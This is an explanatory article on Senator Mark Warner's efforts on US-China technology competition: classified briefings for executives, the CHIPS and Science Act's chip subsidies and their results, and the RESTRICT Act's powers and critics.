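# Senator Mark Warner on AI competition with China and technology security

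## How Warner changed his mind about China, and the classified briefings with Marco Rubio

Mark Warner is a Democratic senator from Virginia and the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the US spy agencies and hears their classified findings. He believes the United States and China are in a strategic contest over artificial intelligence and the chips and networks it depends on. He has pursued that view through classified briefings for American executives, a law that subsidises semiconductor factories, a bill called the RESTRICT Act that would let the government block foreign technology, and disputes over chip exports and Chinese AI models.

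Warner made his fortune in mobile phones. In the 1980s, according to WIRED's *Mark Warner Takes on Big Tech and Russian Spies* (2020), he brokered deals for radio licences that the government was giving away for almost nothing, and he helped a business associate found the company that became Nextel. He then ran a venture capital fund, won the governorship of Virginia in 2001 and entered the Senate in 2009. A Republican colleague, Saxby Chambliss, recruited him to the Intelligence Committee for his knowledge of telecoms. Warner became its vice chairman after the 2016 election, chaired it while Democrats ran the Senate, and became vice chairman again when they lost control. Virginians re-elected him in November 2026 by nearly 23 points, as Virginia Scope's *Warner does not commit to Schumer as Democratic leader* (2026) noted, to a fourth term that he calls his last. Democrats will hold 56 seats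 in the new Senate, and Scott (2026), in *Two Va. senators poised to lead committees after long wait*, predicted that Warner would regain the chairmanship when Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. On 3 December, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer announced a different post for Warner, vice chair of the party's conference, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026).

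The committee matters here because its members can read classified material. In a joint television interview with Marco Rubio, then the committee's senior Republican, Warner claimed a right "to read virtually every classified document" and added that 85 senators outside the committee depend on it for assurances (transcript in Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *ICYMI*, 2023). The access has gaps, and at the time both men were complaining that special counsel investigations had kept them from seeing the classified papers found in the homes of Presidents Trump and Biden. Still, Warner knows more about Chinese espionage than almost anyone who might argue with him, though he often can't show his evidence.

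### From opportunity to rivalry

Warner most fully explained his change of mind on 17 June 2019, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Kenneth A. Moskow Memorial Lecture on Homeland Security and Counterterrorism*. He said he had for years held "pretty traditional conventional views about China". As a former venture capitalist, he looked at a modernising country of 1.3 billion people and "mostly saw opportunity". He expected that China, once inside the World Trade Organization, would sometimes compete with the United States but more often be its partner. As governor, he had travelled to China and celebrated a partnership between Fudan University and Virginia Commonwealth University. But "many, many classified briefings later", he said, "I have fundamentally shifted my viewpoint."

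Warner changed his mind mainly because of Xi Jinping. In his telling, Xi consolidated power in 2015 and 2016, put the Communist Party back in charge of business, society and the military, and began pressing Chinese companies and researchers to act for the Party. Western firms made this easier by giving up intellectual property to enter the Chinese market. Warner had already attacked them for it in April 2018, saying in CNNMoney's *Senator Warner* (2018) that American tech companies had "prostituted themselves".

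Warner's dates for the change vary a little. In 2019 he placed it in the previous three or four years. In a 2023 interview with Schneider, *Sen. Warner on the RESTRICT Act, AI, Bipartisanship on China*, he traced it to about 2010, when he says he joined the committee and found the public and classified pictures of China "almost night and day". Both accounts can be true if he heard the warnings for years before he accepted them. Because the briefings were classified, outsiders can't tell which one changed his mind or what was in it.

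### Huawei and 5G

Warner's best-developed example, the fifth generation of wireless networks (5G), relied on little secret information. He compared the step up to 5G with the move from radio to television. He cared most about who wrote its technical standards, the shared rules that let different makers' equipment work together. Since Sputnik, he argued, Americans had either invented each major technology or set the standards for it, and other countries had followed. With 5G, China was offering buyers of its equipment financing of 120 percent and more, and was sending large numbers of engineers to the standards bodies. He expected the same in AI and quantum computing. He also conceded that these were old American tactics, and that American suppliers had started the 120 percent financing in the 1980s.

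Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, made good equipment and sold it 30 to 40 percent cheaper. Warner's main concern was future software updates rather than a back door already hidden in the equipment. A 5G network runs largely on software, which the supplier keeps updating after installation. As Warner reads Chinese law, a company's duty to the Party comes before its duty to shareholders, so Beijing could order Huawei to send malware in a later update. The argument is fairly strong on its own terms, and an outsider can follow every step. It is also hard to rebut, because no inspection today could rule out such an update. A Huawei spokesperson dismissed such claims in September 2019, in Fast Company's *This senator was Big Tech’s friend—but is now its greatest threat*, and described the firm as a "vendor" tied into global supply chains. When the moderator of the lecture pointed out that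 British diplomats thought they could keep Huawei in commercial networks without endangering intelligence or military ones, Warner replied that Britain's intelligence services weren't the ones making that claim.

He did not want to cut Huawei off altogether. A month before the lecture, the Trump administration had barred American firms from supplying the company, and Warner favoured exemptions for chips that went into its handsets. He argued that there is a difference between "selling component parts to Huawei versus purchasing Huawei". That distinction matches the two jobs of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department. BIS runs export controls, the rules that require a government licence before certain goods or technology may go to certain countries or buyers. It also reviews hardware, software and online services sold in the United States that a hostile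 government might exploit, known in law as information and communications technology and services (ICTS). On Huawei, Warner's position was roughly that BIS should be strict in the second job and looser in the first.

By November 2021 his language had hardened. He told a Fortune conference that competition from China was a "much greater threat than anything we faced with the Soviets", and that 5G was what "woke us up". Morris (2021), in *Sen. Mark Warner calls China a greater challenge than the Cold War*, took the comparison to be about competitive and economic threats. Read that way, it is easy to defend, since the Soviet Union never came close to equipping the world's phone networks. A claim that China is more dangerous in general would need much more support, given what Soviet nuclear weapons could have done.

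### Inside the briefings

After classified briefings changed his own mind, Warner set out to persuade others the same way. He told Schneider that the "classified roadshow briefings" began in 2017, but reporting from the time points to a later start. In May 2019, Byers wrote in *U.S. politicians warn Silicon Valley about doing business with China* that they had begun the previous autumn. Fast Company described a November session for venture capitalists and ten more over the following seven months, which matches the eleven Warner claimed in his June 2019 lecture. The Record's *Senate intel committee to revive ‘roadshow’ on Chinese threats* put the total for 2018 and 2019 at 13, before the pandemic stopped the briefings.

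Fast Company reported that about a dozen investors and the head of the National Venture Capital Association attended the November session in a guarded, soundproof room under the Capitol, leaving their phones and watches outside. They signed nondisclosure agreements, and officials "read in" the group, meaning that they explained the rules for handling what it was about to hear. Warner and Rubio spent half an hour introducing the subject. Senior officials from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the FBI and Homeland Security sat at the table with them. Other sessions included guests from universities and the telecoms industry, and ended with their questions and comments. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, and William Evanina, who ran the counterintelligence center, took part in some sessions. The Republican senators Richard Burr, Susan Collins and John Cornyn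 also attended. The Financial Times, which broke the story, called the sharing of classified material with executives "a highly unusual step".

Evanina later described some of the briefings' content to The Record. Officials explained how China operates in world markets and inside the United States. They told companies which Chinese cyber and national security laws to know about, what data those laws could oblige them to share, and what a Chinese partner in a joint venture would have to do for the state. The sessions also covered AI and quantum computing, according to WIRED. Warner described the commercial risk in May 2019 to Ryssdal and Shin (2019), in *Is it time for U.S. businesses to rethink their Chinese partnerships?*. In his account, an American firm that wants to sell in China has to build a local factory and hand over some of its intellectual property. Three years later, a Chinese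 company has the same product and the same methods. The American firm may lose the Chinese market and then have to compete with the state-subsidized copy everywhere else.

Rubio's case was broader and more ideological. In the 2023 interview he argued that "capitalism didn't change China, China changed capitalism". He said Beijing drew American investment into state-linked companies that refused the audits American companies accept, in a system with no line between civilian and military technology. He also blamed American firms and investors with money in China for lobbying Washington for their own profits against the national interest. Warner, interviewed alongside him, admitted that he too had once expected trade to bring China into the existing order ("We were just wrong on that"). He kept returning to technology, where "second place is not good enough for us". Rubio had a bill to ban TikTok,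 while Warner preferred a standing procedure for judging risky technology from any country, the idea behind the RESTRICT Act.

Warner and Rubio also worked together outside the briefings. In March 2019 they asked the intelligence agencies for a report on Chinese pressure in the bodies that set 5G standards. They cited "anecdotal concerns", but three months later Warner was describing that pressure as established fact. In January 2020 Rubio backed a bill from Warner and Burr to put at least $1 billion into Western alternatives to Huawei.

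In October 2021 Warner, by then chairman, told The Record that he wanted to "take this message back on the road", with a first session tentatively planned for November. Rubio hoped to add state and local officials, whom he saw as targets of Chinese influence operations. It isn't clear whether the November session went ahead as planned, but the briefings did resume. In January 2023 Warner spoke of 20 briefings, and later that year he described a recent one with 40 chief executives of Fortune 200 companies.

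### Evidence that listeners could not check

The agencies chose what to show at these sessions, and executives could not share the material with their own analysts or ask a sceptical China scholar to criticise it. Warner responded partly by bringing a Republican every time, so that companies would not have to rely on the Trump administration's word alone. Evanina thought this gave the sessions "gravitas". Having senators from both parties present does make a partisan motive less likely, but it is much weaker evidence that the material was accurate, since both senators were relying on the same agencies.

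Warner's other answer was to make more of the evidence public. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that frightening the committee in private wasn't enough, and that "we are not doing our job if we don't find ways to declassify more". He could point to one recent release, an estimate that the United States was losing $400 billion to $500 billion of intellectual property a year to China, but he gave no method for it, which makes it hard to check. He said only that Chinese nationals accounted for the "overwhelming majority" of counterintelligence cases, because he wasn't sure that the exact number had been cleared for release. In 2023 he was still complaining that every intelligence director promises to fix overclassification and then fails to follow through. The most practical advice in the briefings probably needed no clearance, since it concerned Chinese data law, which a company's lawyers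 can read for themselves.

Warner said in 2019 that nearly everyone had been receptive to the briefings except private equity, which was heavily invested in Chinese tech companies. He told Schneider that those firms refused even to take the briefing before the pandemic but accepted it afterwards. He was also annoyed by American tech companies that helped with Chinese surveillance projects but balked at working with the US military. C4ISRNET read this as a dig at Google, which had opened an AI center in China and declined to renew a Pentagon AI contract. A financial stake is a good reason to discount a company's objections, though it doesn't make every objection wrong. At the session with the 40 chief executives, one of them said that Warner surely didn't believe Xi would move on Taiwan. Warner took this as a refusal to face facts. But informed people disagree in their forecasts about Taiwan,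 and proof that China steals trade secrets doesn't settle whether Xi will attack.

Early in the 2019 lecture, Warner also raised the danger that warnings about China would turn into suspicion of Chinese people. He cited Vincent Chin, a Chinese American whom two white men beat to death in Detroit in 1982. Warner insisted that his quarrel was with the Communist Party and Xi's government, and he has repeated this in nearly every interview since. He also gave Schneider a tactical reason for being clear about this. When American politicians fail to make that distinction, the Party can tell Chinese communities abroad that the whole policy is racist.

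The line is hard to maintain in practice. In the same lecture, Warner said Chinese spy services were threatening the families of Chinese students in America to make the students bring intellectual property home. If that is right, these students are victims, but universities also have reason to watch them. The country had 360,000 Chinese students, about a third of all its foreign students. Warner called the problem "a hard issue" and feared that inaction would end in a "draconian across-the-board cut". He did not explain how a laboratory should tell a coerced student from any other.

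Nearly all the evidence of the briefings' effects comes from Warner. He told Ryssdal that some companies were willing to rethink their Chinese investments, and that start-up founders now understood why a Chinese investor had offered five times what a Western one would pay. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that university leaders were far more alert than 18 months earlier, and that most had begun to remove Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language centres that he regards as outposts of Chinese intelligence. In these accounts he names no company that dropped a deal or moved a factory because of a briefing. Even if firms did pull back, the trade war, the Huawei ban and the pandemic all happened in the same few years, and any of them could have influenced firms more than the briefings did.

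Warner treated the warnings as only a first step. He told the 2019 audience that "we're still pretty thin" on what the country should do over the next couple of years. A briefing could persuade a rural phone company to stop buying equipment from Chinese companies such as Huawei, but there was no large American supplier to turn to, and Warner admitted that the United States was betting on Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. He thought Washington might have to rethink its reluctance about industrial policy, meaning state support for chosen industries.

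## The semiconductor law: from the 2020 bill to the CHIPS and Science Act

Warner first tried industrial policy with computer chips. On 10 June 2020 he and John Cornyn, the Texas Republican who had joined some of the classified briefings, introduced the Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors (CHIPS) for America Act, a bill to pay companies to build chip factories in the United States. Two years later it became the core of the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided nearly $53 billion in spending, plus a tax credit.

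### Why chip factories became a security question

American firms still lead in designing chips, but most of the manufacturing has moved to Asia. Barnabi's *Competitors and collaborators* gives the commonly cited figures that the United States made 37 percent of the world's chips in 1990 and 12 percent in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) puts the American share of factory capacity in 2022 at about 10 percent. Part of the decline came from growth in East Asia, which added so much capacity that the American share would have shrunk even if no American factory had closed.

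Warner worried more about the most advanced chips. In August 2022 he told an audience in Richmond that the United States made none of them and that Taiwan produced many of the designs from American laboratories, according to VCU News' *At VCU, Sen. Warner says CHIPS Act will bring semiconductor research*. Cornyn puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 90 percent. Warner said that month that it would be an "economic catastrophe" if China cut the island off. His argument holds even if an invasion is unlikely, because a small chance of losing nearly all of the supply justifies paying something for a second source, though it doesn't determine how much.

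AI was hardly part of the case for the bill at first. In the announcement (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2020), Warner listed self-driving cars, supercomputing, augmented reality and connected devices among the things that depend on chips, while Cornyn stressed communications and defence computing. At a think-tank event that July, covered by Breaking Defense, Warner mentioned AI only as one of several industries that might later get similar funding. By December 2025, in *Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), he was arguing that American companies must remain "the undisputed leader in AI hardware". Cornyn (2026), in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China*, now rests most of his case on AI and calls the two chip laws "fortuitous investments". That description is about right, because the senators were trying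 to protect against a break in supply, and the AI boom then made chips far more valuable.

### From bill to law

Cornyn credits Mike Pompeo and Wilbur Ross, the secretaries of state and commerce in the first Trump administration, with raising the problem before he and Warner did (Office of Sen. John Cornyn, *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom*, 2026).

The 2020 bill offered a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories and their equipment, and $10 billion to match whatever states and cities paid a company to build an advanced factory. It also provided $12 billion for research, including $5 billion for an institute on advanced packaging, which connects finished chips so that they run faster together. The provision closest to Warner's worries about 5G was $750 million over ten years for a joint fund with allied governments, which would open only once they agreed to align their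 policies on supply chains and state-run economies. The $10 billion, $12 billion and $750 million add up to roughly the total in ITPro's *Lawmakers propose $22.8B in semiconductor funding*, so that total left out the tax credit.

Congress enacted the bill in stages. In July 2020 the Senate attached a version to the annual defence act, which became law at the start of 2021 with the grant and research programmes but no money for them and no tax credit. In June 2021 the Senate approved $52 billion as part of a larger bill on competition with China, but the House did not pass that bill. Both chambers agreed on a text more than a year later. The House approved the CHIPS and Science Act on 28 July 2022 by 243 votes to 187, with one member voting present. Warner complained of "years of unnecessary delay" in his office's *House Passes Warner Bill to Increase Domestic Semiconductor Production* (2022).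 President Biden signed the act on 9 August.

The name "Warner Bill" gives Warner too much credit. The grant and research programmes come from the bill he wrote with Cornyn, although direct grants replaced the matching fund. The tax credit that Congress enacted comes from a separate 2021 bill by Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden. The two, now the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, point this out in the committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, also helped draft the 2022 act, and he and Chuck Schumer had proposed much of its science half.

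### How the subsidies work

The act put $39 billion into incentives for factories, up to $6 billion of it for loans and loan guarantees, and $11 billion into research. The Commerce Department chooses which projects get grants. It normally pays in stages, as a company reaches milestones such as finishing a building or installing equipment, and it can demand money back if the company misses the final deadline.

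With the tax credit, no official picks the winners. A company that builds a qualifying factory claims a fixed share of the cost, and if the credit exceeds its tax bill, the Treasury pays the difference in cash. Take a factory that costs $15 billion, a figure ITPro cited in 2020, and assume that all of the cost qualifies:

| Version of the credit | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Warner and Cornyn's 2020 bill, through 2024 | 40% | $6 billion |
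| The same bill, in 2026 | 20% | $3 billion |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | 25% | $3.75 billion |
| Rate now in force | 35% | $5.25 billion |

The second row is included because the 2020 credit would have shrunk each year after 2024 and ended in 2027. Congress raised the enacted credit to 35 percent in its 2025 budget law, so a factory that opens this year gets more than it would have under Warner's bill. Companies can also receive grants, and Samsung's equaled 12.8 percent of its planned spending in Texas. At that ratio, the $15 billion factory would receive another $1.9 billion, bringing the public's share to nearly half of its cost.

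The act also requires any company that takes a grant to agree not to materially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The Commerce Department can reclaim the whole award if the company breaks the agreement. Without a rule like this, a company could have taken American money for a plant in Texas and spent the savings on one in China. Congress made an exception for older kinds of chips because several likely recipients already had factories in China.

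### What the money has built

By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. By April of that year, nearly four years after the law passed, the department had paid out only $13.1 billion. Intel had received $7.9 billion of that, about 60 percent, under special terms, and all the other companies together had received a little over $5 billion.

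Some of this slowness is by design, since companies are mostly paid for work they have finished. Excluding Intel, they had completed 24 milestones by April, all before the contractual deadline and about half by the date they had expected. Another 125 were still in progress, nine of them behind schedule. In December 2025, GAO had found one of 40 projects complete, MeriTalk reported.

Warner's claim that America makes no cutting-edge chips is now out of date, because the Taiwanese company TSMC is producing advanced chips in volume at its first Arizona factory. TSMC has also moved the opening of its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027, citing demand from AI customers. Other projects are years behind schedule. Micron's first New York factory was delayed from 2028 to 2030 and Intel's Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030, and Intel has said it might cancel the Ohio plant if it can't find more customers.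 Companies and local officials blamed shortages of skilled workers, environmental reviews and weak demand. Some companies also blamed the wait for federal money, with reason, since the Commerce Department announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law was signed.

Supporters usually quote a forecast for the American share of advanced chips. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) cites analysts who expect that by 2032 the United States will have 28 percent of world capacity for advanced logic chips, the kind that do the computing. It had almost none in 2022. ITIF is a think tank that favours the subsidies, and the forecast depends on factories that companies have not finished.

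### Trump's changes and the Intel stake

In March 2025 Donald Trump urged Congress to scrap the law and use the remaining money to reduce the debt. He thought tariffs would bring the factories anyway. Route Fifty's *Two Texans in Congress defend CHIPS Act* (2025) describes how Cornyn and Michael McCaul, a sponsor of the original House bill, defended the law. Congress kept it, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then sought better terms from the companies, suggesting that grants should cover 4 percent or less of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron met that limit by promising to invest more, without giving up any of their grants.

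The Intel deal went much further. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of the company in return for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was factory funding that Intel had not yet received, and the rest came from a separate programme for military chips. The Commerce Department also removed Intel's remaining milestones and declared all six of its projects complete, because the company had already spent enough on eligible costs. The projects now officially complete include the Ohio plant, which Intel doesn't expect to open until 2030. The government's remaining leverage is its right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

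Young objected that "the intent was not for this to happen under the law", according to the Denver Gazette's *Todd Young says Trump’s federal Intel stake violates the CHIPS Act* (2025). Chalfant (2025) reported in *Uncommon bonds* that another Republican senator called the deal "a step towards socialism". Bernie Sanders, however, had wanted stakes like this years earlier as a fair return for taxpayers. Warner was less definite, saying in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on Intel Corp* (2025) that the stake "may or may not be the right approach". He argued that unrestrained sales of advanced chips to China would erode the value of any investment at home, and asked Congress to look for conflicts of interest. Speaking on the day of the announcement, he did not mention the milestones, which are arguably the bigger loss for a law meant to produce factories.

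The research programme has changed even more. The Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of its $11 billion. Nearly all of the cancelled money was for Natcast, a nonprofit the Biden administration had chosen to run a national chip research centre. The department concluded that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. GAO found that the department had spent only about 5 percent of the research money and had no detailed plan for meeting the CHIPS Act's requirements.

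More of the money now goes directly to companies, sometimes in exchange for shares. One award gave SandboxAQ $500 million to look for new chipmaking materials with AI. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomed a proposed $874 million round for memory, packaging and optical links because it targets bottlenecks in AI computing rather than trying to copy Taiwan's factories. In October the department added as much as $389 million for four firms working on power chips, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

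### Would the factories have come anyway?

Cornyn admitted in 2020 that the plan was "a little bit uncomfortable" for people who believe in free markets. But he replied that South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Germany were already paying for chip factories, so America could not get a free-market outcome by refusing to pay. This is a good answer in principle but a weaker one on cost, especially now that the industry is booming, with world chip sales in March 2026 up 79 percent from a year earlier. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a subsidy for data centres and wants Congress to let it expire. Cornyn's AI argument partly supports the critics, since companies that can sell every advanced chip they make need less public money to build. Cornyn can still answer that demand doesn't determine which country they build in.

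The evidence on that point is mixed. TSMC announced a $12 billion Arizona factory in May 2020, a month before Warner and Cornyn introduced their bill, and Samsung announced its Texas plant in November 2021, before Congress had provided any money. But a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies in June 2021, when the Senate first approved the funding. Some companies also slowed their projects while they waited for awards, though companies negotiating for grants have an incentive to say they need them. Warner's office counted $231 billion in announced investments a year after the law passed (*Sen. Warner on the One-Year Anniversary of the CHIPS and Science Act*, 2023), but that total includes any projects companies would have built without the law. The subsidies probably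 changed where and when some factories were built, but nobody has shown how many.

Cornyn concedes in a July 2026 article that the programme "has not been perfect". He blames the Biden administration for attaching diversity goals and other unrelated policies, and says the law was never meant to create "a government command economy". He also praises the Trump administration for refocusing the programme. He doesn't mention Intel, even though the deal was set to make the government its largest shareholder.

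Warner wanted to limit the danger of a subsidy race by working with allies. In 2020 he spoke of a "coalition of the willing" with a shared industrial policy. Two years later he told Thierry Breton, the European commissioner working on Europe's own chip subsidies, that "we're both competitors and collaborators in this field". He also wanted the allies to protect their lead in chipmaking tools, which he saw as a choke point. His remark to Breton was candid, but his approach leaves the problem mostly unsolved, because a few large companies can still use one government's offer to bargain for more from another. The 2020 bill put domestic spending first, with about $22 billion for programmes at home and $750 million for work with allies.

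The same rivalry is now an argument for keeping the tax credit, which will not cover factories whose construction starts after 31 December 2026. On 19 November Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to extend it for five years. According to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), American chip companies warn that other countries will win the investment if the credit lapses, and former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger points out that China's latest state chip fund, at about $47.5 billion, is larger than the whole American grant programme. The bill is now before the Senate Finance Committee, on which Warner sits.

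## The RESTRICT Act: a general power to block foreign technology

New chip factories did not address the foreign technology that Americans were already using. The federal government had dealt with that technology one company at a time: first Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker, then the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, then TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. Warner compared this approach to "Whac-A-Mole" in his office's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tackle National Security Threats from Foreign Tech* (2023). On 7 March 2023, he and John Thune, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, proposed a standing procedure instead, in a bill called the RESTRICT Act.

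Warner had good examples of the problems delay causes. At the bill's launch, transcribed in Rev's *Bill Allows President Authority To Respond To TikTok Threat* (2023), he said that removing Kaspersky from a government purchasing list had taken years, and that taxpayers were now paying to remove Huawei equipment. He also described a gap between agencies' powers, since the Federal Communications Commission had banned China Mobile and China Telecom from offering telecoms services but had no authority to stop them from selling cloud computing to Americans.

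### The power Commerce already had

On paper, the Commerce Department already had a general procedure for blocking foreign technology. President Trump ordered one in May 2019, and the department set it up in January 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) Rule and Review Process* (2023). The commerce secretary can ban or attach conditions to dealings in ICTS from countries the department regards as foreign adversaries. In 2023 these were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. BIS took over the reviews in 2022, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

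Warner and Thune thought the procedure had a weak legal basis. It relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict commerce to deal with an unusual foreign threat. Congress later added the Berman Amendments, which stop presidents from using that law to block "information or informational materials". Sherman (2023), in *Two New Bills on TikTok and Beyond*, recounts how the amendments defeated Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok, a video app. Federal courts in Washington and Pennsylvania found that the ban at least indirectly regulated people's exchange of information. The RESTRICT Act would have created a separate power without the 1977 law's limits and put the existing rules under it.

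Warner also complained about the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for security risks. CFIUS can only review deals, so it never reviews a foreign app that simply offers its service to Americans.

Warner overstated the gap in existing law in one respect when he told reporters that the bill would add AI, financial technology, quantum communications and e-commerce, "all areas that were not covered earlier". The 2021 rule already listed technology integral to AI and quantum computing. The U.S. Department of Commerce has also done more with its old power than the sponsors implied it could. In April 2021 it was still serving subpoenas, but in June 2024 it barred Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and in January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. Neither action raises much of a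 free-speech problem. Commerce needed the bill mainly for apps that carry speech, where critics had the most reason to worry about it.

### How the bill would have worked

The U.S. Senate's *RESTRICT Act* (2023) named the same six governments and let the commerce secretary add or remove countries. It covered any company under their jurisdiction, and any company that such a company owned, directed or controlled. It covered a transaction if one of these companies had "any interest" in it, even through a service contract. Transactions included using a product and updating its software, which was the risk Warner had feared with Huawei.

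The bill required the secretary to give priority to certain technologies, including AI and machine learning, telecoms networks, drones, quantum computing, biotechnology, e-commerce and popular apps. The secretary could also have acted against technologies that weren't on the list.

Under the RESTRICT Act, Commerce could ban a product with any number of users, but the president could force a sale only if the product had at least one million American users in a year or had sold more than one million units in the country. Several of the bill's priority categories, such as mobile apps and webcams, also covered only products with more than one million users or units sold.

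The RESTRICT Act would let the Commerce Department review, for example, a hypothetical AI assistant with two million American users, run by a Delaware company that a Shanghai firm owns. An agency could refer the app to Commerce, or the secretary could select it. Both companies would meet the ownership test because the Shanghai firm is under Chinese jurisdiction and controls the Delaware one, and the app would be a priority because it is AI. Commerce could demand documents and sworn answers, and would have to consult other departments and the director of national intelligence. It would have 180 days from the start of the review to decide whether the app poses an "undue or unacceptable risk".

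If the answer is yes, the secretary could stop short of a ban and require the company to keep American data on American servers and let auditors in. TikTok had offered a similar arrangement with the software company Oracle, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan Senate proposal sets stage for banning TikTok, other foreign tech* (2023). The secretary could also prohibit the app, for example by barring app stores from carrying it. To force a sale, Commerce has to refer the case to the president, who must decide personally and announce any action within 30 days. The president could not use this power to undo the deal that gave the Shanghai firm its stake if CFIUS had already cleared it. With only 300,000 users, the app would be too small for a forced sale under the bill but could still be banned, so its users could have ended up worse off than users of a large app.

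The company would have 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. For each violation, an app store that ignored the ban would face a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, plus forfeiture of property involved in the offence.

A harder case is an American company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers. The Chinese developer might no longer have an interest in how anyone uses the model, in which case the bill would not apply.

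### What critics found in the text

Critics on the left and right called the bill vague, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Heritage Foundation's *TikTok* called it "far more expansive and vague" than a House bill aimed at Chinese social media. In his office's *Thune Discusses Bipartisan Effort to Tackle Foreign-Adversary Technology Threats Like TikTok* (2023), Senator John Thune answered that the bill was "narrowly tailored" because it covered technology from just six countries.

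He was right about whose technology the bill covered, but it defined the risks loosely. It never defined "undue or unacceptable", and after listing sabotage, catastrophic damage to infrastructure, election interference and coercion, it added a catch-all for any other such risk to national security. Sherman liked the bill's range of remedies, but thought the category that includes steering American policy in a foreign government's favour was "potentially boundless". Senator Dan Sullivan, a cosponsor, unintentionally illustrated the problem at the launch. He wondered whether the Chinese Communist Party was behind TikTok videos opposing Willow, an oil project in his state of Alaska, though he allowed that American environmental groups might have made them popular. An administration that disliked a political campaign could make the same guess and have the bill's powers to act on it.

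Thune's better defence was that most of this wording was old. The tests that the U.S. Department of Commerce applies under Trump's 2019 order also cover sabotage, catastrophic effects and any other "unacceptable risk" to national security. The bill made a larger change to the checks on whoever applies those tests.

Thune rejected the claim that the bill excluded judicial review, and he was correct that a company could go to court. But judges could have overturned an order only if it was unconstitutional or "in patent violation of a clear and mandatory statutory command". They could not have considered whether an agency acted arbitrarily, a normal ground for review that had helped TikTok win in Washington in 2020.

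Congress would have had little control either. In The Wall Street Journal's *Our Bill is the Best Way to Counter the TikTok Threat* (2023), Warner and Thune wrote that Congress could "overturn certain decisions made by the president". The bill's special procedure for doing so covered only the commerce secretary's list of adversary countries, not bans or forced sales, and the president could veto any resolution passed under it.

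The bill required less disclosure than Warner had called for. He said at the launch that the government must "show its cards", and that officials had hurt their own case against Huawei by declassifying too little. That was a fair lesson from his briefings, where listeners could not check the evidence. Yet the bill required Commerce to publish its reasons only "if practicable" and consistent with national security and law enforcement. It also exempted the review records from freedom-of-information requests and let judges see sensitive evidence without showing it to the company. Sherman still counted the declassification clause as progress, and it was better than nothing, but an administration could have complied with it without publishing anything.

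The sponsors differed somewhat in tone on free speech. Thune told the Senate that the bill would do "NOTHING to restrict the content Americans can post online". That is true of what they post, but the bill could have restricted where they post it, and users of a banned platform would lose their audiences there. Warner was more candid, accepting that restrictions on social media apps face "a higher level of scrutiny". That scrutiny would have come from the Constitution, since the bill set no stricter test for apps that carry speech.

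EFF wanted Congress to pass a privacy law instead, so that no company, Chinese or American, could collect so much data. Jerry Moran, a Republican cosponsor, agreed that the country needed such a law, but he wanted it in addition to the bill. Moran had the stronger argument, because a privacy law can't stop a hostile software update.

### Could a VPN user have gone to prison?

The most damaging online claim about the bill was that it would imprison people for using a VPN, software that can hide a user's location and so get around a ban. Swann (2023), in *Would the RESTRICT Act criminalize the use of VPNs?*, checked an Instagram claim that merely having a VPN would be a felony and rated it "Mostly False". The bill never mentioned VPNs, but Ashley Gorski of the American Civil Liberties Union told Swann that prosecutors could use its penalties against someone who used a VPN to reach TikTok if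 it were banned.

A spokesperson for Warner denied this, telling the Daily Dot that criminal penalties required "sabotage or subversion", "catastrophic effects" on infrastructure or interference in an election. The bill's text does not support that reading. Those phrases come from section 3, which lists the risks that justify an order. The penalties in section 11 apply to anyone who wilfully violates any order under the act. Section 11 also forbids "any other action with intent to evade" an order. FIRE, a free-speech group, singled out that clause.

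The bill also didn't support Thune's assurance that only companies could face prosecution. It defined a "person" as "a natural person", meaning a human being. This looks like a drafting error, since the penalties section treats prison for natural persons as a special case, but it certainly doesn't exempt individuals. The sponsors' statement that the 1977 emergency law carries the same penalties was better supported.

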